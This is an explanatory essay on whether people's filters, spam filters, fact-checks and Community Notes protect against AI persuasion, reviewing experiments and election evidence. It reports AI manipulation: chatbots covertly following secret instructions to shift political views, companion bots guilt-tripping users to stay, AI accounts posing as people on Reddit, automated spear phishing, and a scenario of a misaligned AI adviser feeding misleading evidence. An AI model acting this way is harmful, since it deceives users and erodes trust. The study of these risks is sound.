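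Vigilance about sources may also work poorly on machines. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* suggests that AI text may not trigger the mechanisms people evolved to track human speakers, and that it gets past their checks on content by imitating scientific writing. This is a hypothesis about evolution. There is better evidence in the finding that labeling messages as AI-generated does not make people harder to persuade. Mercier's case rests largely on persuaders who addressed crowds and could not answer each person's objections, so it applies less to a persuader that can.

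*AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) describes the aim as calibrated vigilance, or scrutiny in proportion to how unreliable a claim is likely to be. Readers can miss that aim by trusting too easily or by withholding trust too long. They should judge likely reliability from the evidence they have, since they can't see an AI system's true error rate. Epistemic learned helplessness, which means giving almost no trust to a whole class of arguments, is a crude form of calibration. It suits people who know they can't judge the arguments in that class more accurately.

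The philosopher Neil Levy raises a different difficulty in *Bad Beliefs*. Nobody can work out for themselves whether a vaccine is safe or the climate is warming, so everyone relies on others for most of what they know, and Levy thinks they are right to. He argues that people often hold false beliefs because they responded reasonably to misleading signals about whom to trust, and that the better remedy is to clean up those signals. Alexander's own policy supports Levy's point. When he stopped judging arguments about the Bronze Age and began to rely on professors, he had to judge which authorities to trust instead.

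The second problem is usually easier, but the authorities can be wrong together. A law student commenting on Alexander's essay had been researching the history of eugenics and found that almost everyone involved had very convincing legal and scientific arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the US Supreme Court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell* in 1927, only Pierce Butler dissented, and he gave no reasons. Someone who followed the most respected lawyers and scientists of the day, or the best arguments, would have been on the wrong side. A person who refused to be argued into it would have been right, perhaps by luck.

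### What not listening costs

Alexander calls epistemic learned helplessness a useful safety valve, but he is glad that some people never acquire it. He thinks these people are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, and also that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is false. Medicine combines the two attitudes. Most doctors wisely ignore an exciting new study until a smaller number of specialists have examined it, repeated it and pooled the results. They change their practice when the specialists report their findings. If they ignored the specialists too, treatments would not improve.

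A public that couldn't tell honest AI from manipulative AI would have trouble with the last step. Suppose half the arguments people hear come from the ordinary speaker in the table and half from the skilled persuader, and people can't tell which is which. A convincing argument should then raise their belief in a claim from 20% to only about 29%. The honest speakers are as reliable as before, but their arguments now justify a much smaller change in belief, even if the persuaders have convinced no one.

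For example, someone who is 80% sure that a safe treatment is dangerous gives it a 20% chance of being safe. A convincing case from a speaker they knew to be honest would raise that to 60% and change their mind. The same case from a source they can't identify should raise it only to 29%, so they would keep the false belief. If everyone who holds that belief is in the same position, they can all hear a good argument against it, weigh it correctly and still be wrong.

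## Whether individual filters hold against AI persuaders at scale

Researchers supplied the audience in the experiments where AI outperformed expert persuaders. AI has persuaded far fewer people when researchers and campaigns have had to find an audience themselves. This difference is the main evidence that individual filters still work, and nearly all of that evidence concerns politics.

### What a persuaded voter costs

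Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and video advertising costs $100, but they discounted the measured effect only for advertising. Both calculations start from a rise in support of about 5 percentage points that remained a month after the survey experiment. The researchers kept all of that effect for chatbots but only 1% of it for advertisements, the lowest figure that any of their 12 experts gave.

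Campaign practitioners reported that 1,000 views of an advertisement cost about $50, or five cents each. If each view produces 0.0005 of a vote (1% of 5 percentage points), a vote costs $100. The table shows the same calculation with other assumptions.

| Share of the survey effect that survives in real life | Cost per vote, advertisements | Cost per vote, chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest expert) | $100 | $4,800 to $7,400 |
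| 14% (median expert) | $7 | $340 to $530 |
| 60% (highest expert) | $1.70 | $80 to $120 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

If advertisements and chatbot conversations both keep 14% of their effect, as the median expert estimates, advertisements are about 50 to 75 times cheaper. Chatbots are cheaper only if advertisements keep about 1% of their effect and conversations keep at least half to three-quarters of theirs.

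Applying the same discount to both probably underestimates chatbots' effect. The experts were judging YouTube advertisements, which play whether or not anyone is looking. Someone who clicks on an invitation and types a reply is already attentive, and the cost of a conversation includes recruiting them. But even if a chatbot kept its whole effect and advertisements kept only 14% of theirs, the chatbot would cost about seven to ten times as much per vote.

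However, $7 a vote seems implausibly low. When Allcott and colleagues removed political advertisements from people's feeds before the 2020 election, they found no detectable effect on opinions of the candidates. The true figure for advertisements may therefore be nearer 1%, and it is unclear which method is cheaper.

It is clearer that chatbots reach fewer people. Prolific, the survey platform that the $48 figure comes from, has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and chatbot conversations with all of them would produce about 5,500 votes. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising would reach 42 million viewers, which would produce 21,000 votes even under the 1% assumption.

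Better models only partly change this. The newer chatbots that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026 were about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video on in-state tuition. If their lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per vote would fall by a third, but the campaign would still have to find people willing to talk to a chatbot.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company that owns a popular chatbot has no such recruitment problem, because its users keep coming back. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla imitated such a company by building a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads. They emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in three states and offered money, but only 4,423 people enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand.

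Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It could raise the subject once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally.
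- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The remaining 632 used the ordinary chatbot and then, in the final survey, had one conversation with a chatbot that set out to change their view of basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36. The researchers also treated one survey question, about paying every adult $1,500 a month, as a referendum. The covert chatbot shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the overt conversation by 21.

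One problem was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. The researchers had chosen the subject because it is relevant to everyday conversations about jobs and money, and they expected nearly everyone in the first group to hear about it. After five weeks, only a third had. They then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention, but the chatbot had raised the subject in only 3.4% of its conversations.

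However, the formula at the start of this reference suggests that low exposure was the smaller part of the problem. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on those who heard it. Reaching everyone would therefore have roughly doubled the average effect, to a fifth of the effect of one overt conversation. Hearing the argument more often didn't seem to increase the effect either. People whose earlier chats had offered the most openings heard it more than twice as often as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no further.

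A passing remark is a much weaker treatment than an argument. The covert chatbot used a median of 54 words on basic income in the conversations where it came up, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. The covert chatbot's effect also had time to fade before the researchers measured it, whereas they measured the overt chatbot's effect immediately. In an earlier test on the same service, they paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it positively. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations at first, and the shift was 0.10 three weeks later. Covert instructions seem to work better when people are already discussing the subject.

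Velez and colleagues argue that covert persuasion also has a commercial cost. People who used the persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, with differences of 0.12 to 0.14 points on a five-point scale. That looks like a weak deterrent, since they trusted the chatbot as much as the comparison group did and used it about as often, although the researchers were paying them to use it.

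A determined company could probably do better than this experiment. It could train a model to persuade instead of only instructing it to, and its users would not know they were in a study. But the researchers made persuasion easier by paying for ten conversations a week and choosing a subject on which few people have firm views. Even a tiny effect matters with enough users. A chatbot that changed the votes of 1% of 100 million voters would change a million votes.

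### Campaign texts in the 2026 midterms

American campaigns also used chatbots to text voters in 2026. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) explains that a person usually writes the first message and the AI takes over when someone replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that these systems can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

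Few people replied to the texts. Marty Santalucia, a partner in a firm that sells the service, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond. But his firm had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Both figures may be right if voters received several texts each. A group supporting one candidate in a Wisconsin court election told Wisconsin Public Radio that its AI assistant had texted more than 1.1 million people and that over 10,000 had responded. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites another campaign with a response rate of 1.7%.

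If each of the 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin had raised support for the candidate by 5 percentage points, they would have gained about 500 votes in total. That estimate is generous, because many replies to political texts are probably short and some are rude. Santalucia said only 10% to 20% of those who respond exchange ten or more messages.

### AI advertisements and influence operations

Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times the amount spent in 2024 (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). The Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 of these ads by early September (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). Most of the videos did not disclose the use of AI (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made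 ads*, 2026). Republican groups paid for about nine-tenths of the advertising, and their party lost heavily. Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology (Javaid, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026).

Foreign governments have had trouble finding an audience too. In 2024 OpenAI published its first report on influence operations that used its models. It rated none of the five networks covered above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads, meaning they posted on several platforms without reaching real audiences. Tadepalli points out that many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

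Influence operations without AI had the same difficulty. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) linked Americans' survey answers to their Twitter feeds from the 2016 election. One percent of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to posts from Russian accounts, and the most exposed users were mainly strong Republicans. The researchers found no meaningful link between seeing the posts and changes in attitudes or voting.

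AI mostly makes propaganda easier to write. In *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a Russian-linked news site that began using OpenAI's tools. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and participants in an experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. But publishing more articles doesn't by itself attract readers.

### What the absence of visible persuasion can show

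Tadepalli, like Simon, blames these failures on the difficulty of getting attention, since a real canvasser has to keep people from shutting the door. Simon adds that the same difficulty limits helpful persuasion, such as a chatbot's attempts to get people to stop smoking.

Tadepalli also looks for AI persuasion in the election results. If Republican AI advertising had changed many minds, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

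This comparison can detect only very large effects. Nine-tenths of $187 million is about $168 million, which would buy 1.7 million votes at the $100 a vote that Chen and colleagues assumed for ordinary advertising. If 110 million people voted, that would be about 1.5% of the total, too few to detect when polls miss by four points for other reasons. At $7 a vote, the same money would buy more than 23 million votes, which everyone would have noticed. The election is therefore good evidence against extremely effective AI advertising but provides little evidence about a modest effect. Polls also pick up persuasion that has already happened, so only a late change of mind would show up as a polling error.

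The evidence on influence operations has a different weakness, which is that it covers only the operations that were detected. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) calls the known cases a lower bound, because AI companies don't catch every operation and can't monitor models that people run on their own computers. Careful operations are the most likely to escape notice, and they may also be the most persuasive.

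AI advertisements are a weak test of AI persuaders. Viewers are as indifferent to a video made with AI as to any other political advertisement, and the video cannot answer their objections. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is much better evidence because it had a randomly assigned comparison group and used a chatbot in ordinary conversation.

### When one message is enough

A political campaign has to move many people, but a fraudster may need only one victim and one lapse of attention. Suppose each message has a 0.5% chance of getting past a person's filters, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* messages gets through is:

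1 − 0.995ⁿ

If a filter has an independent 199 in 200 chance of stopping each message, the chance that at least one gets through is 9.5% for 20 messages and about 92% for 500, so the filter fails almost everyone if the persuader can keep trying.

Limited attention cancels this advantage if every sender sends more, but not if only the persuaders do. Suppose someone receives 400 messages a day, 40 of them from persuaders, and reads 40 at random, including about four from persuaders. If only the persuaders send ten times as many, 400 of the 760 messages come from them, and the person reads about 21 of those and 19 honest ones, down from 36. People then need to choose messages by source instead of at random. Someone who opens messages only from people they know will read none of the extra 360, unless a persuader impersonates one of them.

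The calculation also assumes that everyone is equally easy to reach. Suppose instead that one person in ten has a 5% chance of falling for each message and the other nine have no chance at all. The average is still 0.5%. Twenty messages get through to 6.4% of people, but 500 get through to only 10%, and sending more reaches no one else. On this assumption, volume mostly ensures that a persuader finds everyone who is vulnerable.

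Filters can work for most people most of the time and still let through a great deal of harm, as fraud shows. Americans reported losing $16.6 billion to internet crime in 2024, according to the FBI, though not all of this involved persuasion and little of it can be attributed to AI.

### Messages that used to take effort

People often judge a message by how much effort the sender put into it. They take a carefully written letter as a sign that the sender has thought about them, and a clumsy one as a sign of a mass mailing. AI makes this cue unreliable because it can write a careful letter to everyone.

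Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert measured the loss in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), using job applications on the website Freelancer.com. Before AI writing tools arrived, employers favoured applicants whose cover letters closely fitted the job, and those applicants were more likely to do it well. Afterwards, employers could no longer learn much about an applicant from a well-fitted letter. Galdin and Silbert estimate that if employers could learn nothing from letters, the ablest fifth of workers would be hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Most of these applicants were not deceiving anyone, but employers still lost a useful filter because a well-fitted letter now took little effort to write.

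Fraudsters have sometimes made their messages unconvincing on purpose, and *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) offers an explanation. Sending an email takes almost no effort, but talking a victim into paying takes hours. A ridiculous story puts off sceptical people, who would otherwise reply and drop out later, so the fraudster can spend that time on the few who still respond.

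Fraudsters who use a chatbot don't need to be so selective. At the five cents per conversation that Chen and colleagues paid for their model, they can afford to talk to sceptics as well. People who have so far been safe because scams were obviously absurd may start receiving plausible ones.

Early tests suggest that AI can write personalized messages that get past people's filters. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) reports a test of phishing emails on 101 volunteers. About 12% clicked the link in an ordinary mass email. When an AI system researched each person online and wrote a personal message, 54% clicked, the same as for messages by human experts. The sample was small, and the rates would probably be lower among people who hadn't agreed to receive emails.

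### What phishing trials show about vigilance

Many employers train their staff to recognise phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into opening a link or giving away a password. They then send staff harmless imitations to see who clicks. These exercises are among the few large tests of whether people stay vigilant when they are busy with ordinary work and not expecting a test.

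Results from phishing training are discouraging. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho et al., 2025) describes one of the largest trials, with more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system. Over eight months, the researchers sent ten fake phishing emails and randomly assigned people to receive different kinds of training, or none, when they clicked. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. People who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

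One reason is that most people who landed on a training page spent less than a minute there. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to click later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

In *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), Daniele Lain, Kari Kostiainen and Srdjan Čapkun followed 14,733 employees of an organisation for 15 months and found that about a third clicked on at least one simulated phishing email. Showing a training page to people who had clicked did not make them more resistant and may have made them slightly less so, perhaps because they felt better protected than they were.

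In the hospital trial, more than half of recipients fell for at least one of ten emails, about as the volume calculation predicts, so the lapses were not confined to a gullible few. The wording of the email mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a message about updating an Outlook password, while about 31% fell for one about a change to the holiday policy. An AI persuader that can test hundreds of openings will find one that works as well as the holiday email.

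Phishing differs from most persuasion in ways that make it harder to resist. One careless click counts as a failure, even if the person becomes suspicious a second later, and employees cannot ignore their email as they can a political text. The trials also don't measure false alarms. Still, if people barely improve when their employer trains and tests them, one lesson or a warning they read months ago is unlikely to keep them alert to AI persuaders.

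### Accounts that pretend to be a crowd

Someone who distrusts one stranger may still be impressed when twenty strangers agree. In *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2026), Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn that one operator could use thousands of AI accounts, each with its own history and style, to join communities and create an appearance of agreement. People could detect older bots by their repeated text, but a language model can phrase the same opinion differently every time.

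The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli, who describes the accounts, doubts that they changed anyone's mind. So far there is more evidence that such accounts exist than that they influence people.

In a secret experiment on Reddit, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Change My View, a forum where people post an opinion and reward any reply that changes it. Over four months the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the AI comments earned the reward three to six times as often as human comments, and no user voiced suspicion that an AI had written them. The researchers decided not to publish the study after the forum's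 moderators complained that nobody had consented.

The experiment took place outside a laboratory, with unpaid readers. But people go to that forum to hear opposing arguments, so they had already lowered the filters that matter most. The experiment suggests that AI accounts can do well wherever people are looking for replies. People also look for replies in support groups and product reviews, though they may not be looking for arguments there.

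### Persuaders that people invite in

Choosing sources, ignoring advertisements and refusing to answer strangers all work by limiting exposure or attention to a persuader. People who ask a chatbot for advice bypass these filters. Their probabilities of exposure and attention are both close to 1, as in a forced-exposure experiment, so persuasion depends almost entirely on whether they accept what the chatbot says.

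The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a voter in the Los Angeles mayoral primary who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt and asked Anthropic's Claude how to vote. Claude advised choosing the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman. The advice may have been sensible, but the voter had no easy way to tell.

Requests for voting recommendations are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which almost 6% touched on politics or social issues, about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. But if Americans had 100 million chatbot conversations a day, 0.01% would be 10,000 requests a day, or half a million over the last 50 days of a campaign, and no one would have to pay to recruit the voters who made them.

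People also have good reasons to trust an assistant that has helped them before. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* imagines a politician who ignores an AI adviser's warning about an infrastructure bill, which leads to repairs that cost $40 million. The politician learns to listen when the AI objects. If the AI later presents misleading evidence on something that matters more, the politician may feel uneasy but still follow its advice because no better adviser is available.

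This is only a scenario, but it points to another problem with judging a chatbot by its record. A chatbot may have given good advice when neither it nor its owner had a stake in the answer, but that reveals little about what it will say when one of them does. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) attributes the problem to the priorities of the companies that own these systems, which now include selling advertisements.

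Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, can also be direct in holding users' attention. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that about two-fifths of the farewells they studied drew replies meant to keep the user in the conversation, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies led people to send up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. Curiosity and anger kept them talking more than enjoyment did.

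A person who wants to leave a conversation but stays has lost control of their attention, even if nobody has tried to change their opinions yet. *Risks from AI persuasion* lists limiting the time people spend with AI as a possible safeguard. But loneliness is a common reason for using an AI companion, and lonely people who limit their time with one also lose company.

### Writing with a biased assistant

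Writing aids also get past people's filters, because users see a suggested sentence ending as a convenient phrase rather than someone else's argument. If they accept the suggestion, any opinion it expresses appears in their own text.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from a version of GPT-3 instructed to favour one side. People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to write a paragraph agreeing with its position. They were also more likely to hold that opinion in a survey afterwards, and most had not noticed the bias.

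Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this with two experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty and standardised testing, and their attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side. The shift was larger than among people who had read similar suggestions as ordinary text, so the writing itself seems to contribute.

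Warning people about the bias, either before or after the task, did not reduce the effect. By contrast, the warning that Orchinik and Rand tested roughly halved persuasion by chatbots in open conversation. A likely explanation is that people in a conversation can see which words are the chatbot's and discount them, while people using a writing aid have to discount words they have just chosen to present as their own.

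These experiments measured opinions soon after a single writing task, on questions where many people can see both sides. They do not show how long the change lasts or whether it accumulates over months of daily use. The effect of covert persuasion did not build up over Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment, but their participants only read the chatbot's remarks.

### Who is least protected

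Individual filters protect people best when a stranger raises a subject that they already know well and they lose nothing by ignoring the stranger. The filters become less effective as these conditions disappear.

An everyday chatbot can bring people who take little interest in politics arguments that they rarely hear and are poorly prepared to answer. Politically engaged people, by contrast, are the most likely to raise politics with a chatbot but the hardest to persuade. In a survey of 1,892 people for *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), 15% of voters planned to seek political information from chatbots, with young voters and voters of colour the most likely to do so. Asking a chatbot makes people more dependent on its honesty, though it does not make them gullible.

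People who have to respond to messages are also exposed. A hospital employee must open emails about working conditions, and a jobseeker or small trader has to answer strangers. If jobseekers and traders ignored every unfamiliar message, they would miss job offers and customers as well as scams.

People who have nobody else to ask may have the least protection. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people had to match the lengths of lines after hearing a group of actors unanimously give the wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, they went along with the group only about a twentieth of the time. Someone who spends hours a day with a chatbot and rarely talks to anyone else may have nobody to contradict it.

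## Filters run by institutions and software

People who can't keep checking messages can hand the work to an editor, a spam filter, a group of volunteers or an AI assistant. Such a filter works even when its user is tired or rushed, and one improvement protects everyone who relies on it. But people rarely see what it removed, so they have little chance to notice its mistakes.

### How a spam filter weighs words

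Email filtering is the clearest success. According to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, and stops nearly 10 million spam emails a minute. Google doesn't say how many legitimate emails Gmail mistakenly blocks. If Gmail missed one in a thousand unwanted emails at that volume, about 14 million a day would get through.

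Early filters used handwritten rules. Paul Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, found that a rule against the single word "click" caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly caught 1.2% of his honest mail. As he made his rules stricter, they blocked more honest mail. He then tried a Bayesian filter, which learns from examples:

1. The software takes about 4,000 spam emails and 4,000 honest ones and counts how often each word appears in each pile.
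2. It gives each word a spam probability, p = s / (s + 2h), where s is the word's count in spam divided by the number of spam emails, and h is the same figure for honest mail. Graham doubled h to make false alarms rarer, and kept every probability between 0.01 and 0.99. A word that appears 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the honest mail gets 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.005), or 0.91.
3. When a new email arrives, the software picks the 15 words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

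P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

4. It blocks the email if P is above 0.9.

The formula starts from even odds and treats the words as independent evidence, so each word multiplies the odds of spam by p / (1 − p). Graham's example is an unusual spam with seven suspicious words and eight innocent ones. "Madam", "promotion" and "republic" each multiplied the odds by 99. Together the suspicious words raised the odds to about 2.2 billion to 1, and the innocent words, including "sorry" and "shortest", divided them by about 240 million. That left odds of about 9 to 1, or a probability of 90.3%, just enough to block the email.

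Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, reports that an improved Bayesian spam filter missed four of about 1,750 spams in a month. It wrongly blocked five of about 7,740 legitimate emails. These figures come from one programmer's inbox, where the legitimate email was full of technical words that spammers seldom used.

### Why spammers adapt

If the sender of that borderline spam had added the word "continuation", which had a spam probability of 0.01 in Graham's mail, the word would have displaced the weakest of the 15 words and lowered the email's spam probability from 90% to 2%.

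Spammers can get an email through a filter by padding it with innocent words, a technique that *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) describes as "Bayesian poisoning". The padding can also spoil the filter's statistics if the user later trains the filter on that email. Spammers have to guess which words will help unless they learn which emails arrived, which lets them find a list that works.

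Retraining counters some of these tricks. When spammers misspell a word to avoid the filter, the misspelling soon becomes stronger evidence of spam than the word itself, because honest mail hardly ever contains it. Graham also wanted each filter to learn from its user's own mail. The word "continuation" helps a spam email get past a programmer's filter but not a florist's, and a spammer can't test an email against thousands of different filters before sending it.

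Filters also weaken the messages that get through. Graham expected filters to catch any real sales pitch, leaving spammers with a neutral sentence and a link, which would sell very little. In 2008 computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers, and tracked almost 350 million emails advertising an online pharmacy. Receiving servers accepted fewer than a quarter of them, and only about one in 15,000 test messages to Gmail reached the inbox. The campaign produced 28 attempted purchases, or about one for every 12 million emails.

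### What persuasion lacks

Spam filters had a clear target. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* describes the language of spam as a distinctive genre, often about subjects that honest mail rarely mentions. Marketing emails are harder to classify. *Shades of Gray* cites an estimate that a third of users consider them spam, while two-thirds are happy to get them from senders they know. Most persuasion is at least as hard to classify as marketing. An honest case for a policy and a manipulative one may use the same words and even the same facts, as Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories.

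Spam filters also get fast feedback, because each "report spam" click adds a labelled example. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* describes a language model, trained on spam and phishing, that blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times more user reports each day. But someone who has been manipulated usually doesn't know it, so they don't report it. Graham's scheme treats every email the user doesn't report as honest, so a persuasion filter trained that way would learn to let more of the most successful manipulation through.

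The third advantage is that an email provider gains little from delivering spam and may lose customers over it. A social media company, by contrast, earns money from the attention that a provocative post attracts.

AI may erode the first advantage even for email, since phishing messages that a model writes for one person need not share recognisable features with others. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* found that language models can also detect phishing, and do so better when asked whether an email is suspicious than when asked what it is for. Its researchers still think the models help attackers more than defenders. Google's *Gmail's protections are strong and effective* (2025) repeats the 99.9% figure for phishing and malware. But a filter could miss most carefully personalised emails and still reach 99.9% if those emails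 are a tiny share of the total.

### Editors, fact-checkers and ranking software

Editors receive far more material than they can publish and use their judgment to choose what to include. In 1950, David Manning White studied an editor who selected news agency reports for an American newspaper and found that he rejected about nine-tenths of them. To reach the newspaper's readers, a persuader first had to get past someone who rejected material every day. Editors can fail by sharing the same blind spots, and their readers won't know which stories were left out.

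Fact-checkers research claims that are already circulating and publish a verdict. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks in four countries in 2021 and found that the fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by 0.59 points on a five-point scale. Most of the effects were still visible two weeks later. Cameron Martel and David Rand found that fact-checkers' warning labels cut belief in false headlines by about 28% on average, and by about 13% even among the people who trusted fact-checkers least. The main weakness is capacity, because a fact-check can take a day, while an AI persuader can make dozens of claims in one private conversation.

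Ranking software uses a record of what people clicked on to sort the posts a user could see, putting those most likely to hold the user's attention at the top. It fails when those posts are misleading. But a feed without ranking can be worse. Around the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first for three months. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

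### Community Notes

X, formerly Twitter, lets volunteers add corrections to misleading posts. One volunteer writes a short note, others rate it, and software determines whether the public sees it under the post. Meta adopted a similar system when it ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025. Under the rules in Meta's *Community Notes*, a note appears only if people who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful.

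A simple majority vote would let the larger political camp decide. *Community Notes by X* explains how X avoids this. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. The software then fits this model to all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

- The rater intercept is high for people who rate most notes generously.
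- The rater factor and note factor are positions on a spectrum. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, and negative when they are on opposite sides.
- The note intercept is the helpfulness that remains after the other terms have explained what they can.

The software adjusts all the numbers until its predictions fit the ratings as well as possible. The left-right spectrum emerges from which raters tend to agree with each other, without any labels for their politics. The fitting also penalises large numbers, and in X's published settings the penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on factors. The model therefore attributes a note's popularity to political camp wherever possible. Under X's main rule, a note needs an intercept of at least 0.40 to appear.

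Suppose 80 raters have a factor of +1 and 20 have a factor of −1, the overall mean is 0.30, the rater intercepts are zero, and there is no penalty.

| | Partisan note | Note that both camps like |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from the 80 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Rating from the 20 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Simple average | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Note factor | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Note intercept | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Appears on the post | No | Yes |

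The partisan note wins the vote but has a lower intercept, because the model attributes much of its support to the raters' camp.

The notes that appear seem to be mostly accurate, although both camps can share a mistake. Medical researchers checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines for a 2024 study in *JAMA* and judged 97.5% entirely accurate. The more common failure is that a true note never appears because one side dislikes it. By October 2024 volunteers had written 1.28 million notes on 738,000 posts, but about 91% of those posts displayed none. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group and frequent critic of X, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 American election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. It found that X was not showing the notes to all users on 74% of them.

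Notes are also slow because they need ratings from both sides before they appear. In a Bloomberg analysis of false posts about the Israel-Hamas war in 2023, a typical note took more than seven hours. X now accepts notes drafted by AI, which could reduce the time spent writing but not the wait for ratings.

Comparisons with similar posts that had no note suggest that a note cuts reposts by about 46% and views by about 14% after it appears, but by only about 12% and 6% over the post's whole life. The two figures for reposts imply that about three-quarters of the reposts a post would get without a note happen before the note appears. Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found no evidence that introducing the system reduced overall engagement with misleading posts, and the most likely reason is that notes appear too slowly.

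The method also needs a public message that many people from both camps can read. A chatbot's reply to one person has no other readers to rate it.

### AI filters that work for one person

A filter for private conversations has to run on the user's side. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI researcher Beth Barnes proposes machine-learning systems that separate manipulative from usefully informative content, so that people can filter what they read and watch. One version is a browser extension that alters text and video to keep the ideas but remove the charisma, for example by using less attractive actors. In Barnes's optimistic scenario, most people use an extension that lets through only material from certified humans and AI systems certified as truthful.

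Filtering out charisma would do little against a chatbot that persuades with large numbers of factual claims. A filter would have to judge whether those claims were true and fairly chosen.

Barnes thinks training a system to explain things correctly is harder than training one to persuade. To train a persuader, a developer can ask people whether they changed their minds. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations. Training a truthful explainer requires experts to check the explanations. A reader of Barnes's essay added that in philosophy nobody knows what makes an explanation correct, so even experts could not check them. The same problem would affect a filter for moral and political arguments.

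Barnes thinks there is probably a "point of no return" after which the owners of persuasive systems could take over any attempt to guarantee truthfulness, but that people who had already adopted a good filter would still be protected by it.

A less ambitious proposal is middleware, which the political scientist Francis Fukuyama and colleagues at Stanford put forward in 2020. Independent companies would rank or label the posts on a large platform, and each user would choose which service to use, perhaps one from a newspaper or a church. The social network Bluesky already lets people subscribe to feeds and labelling services that other users have built.

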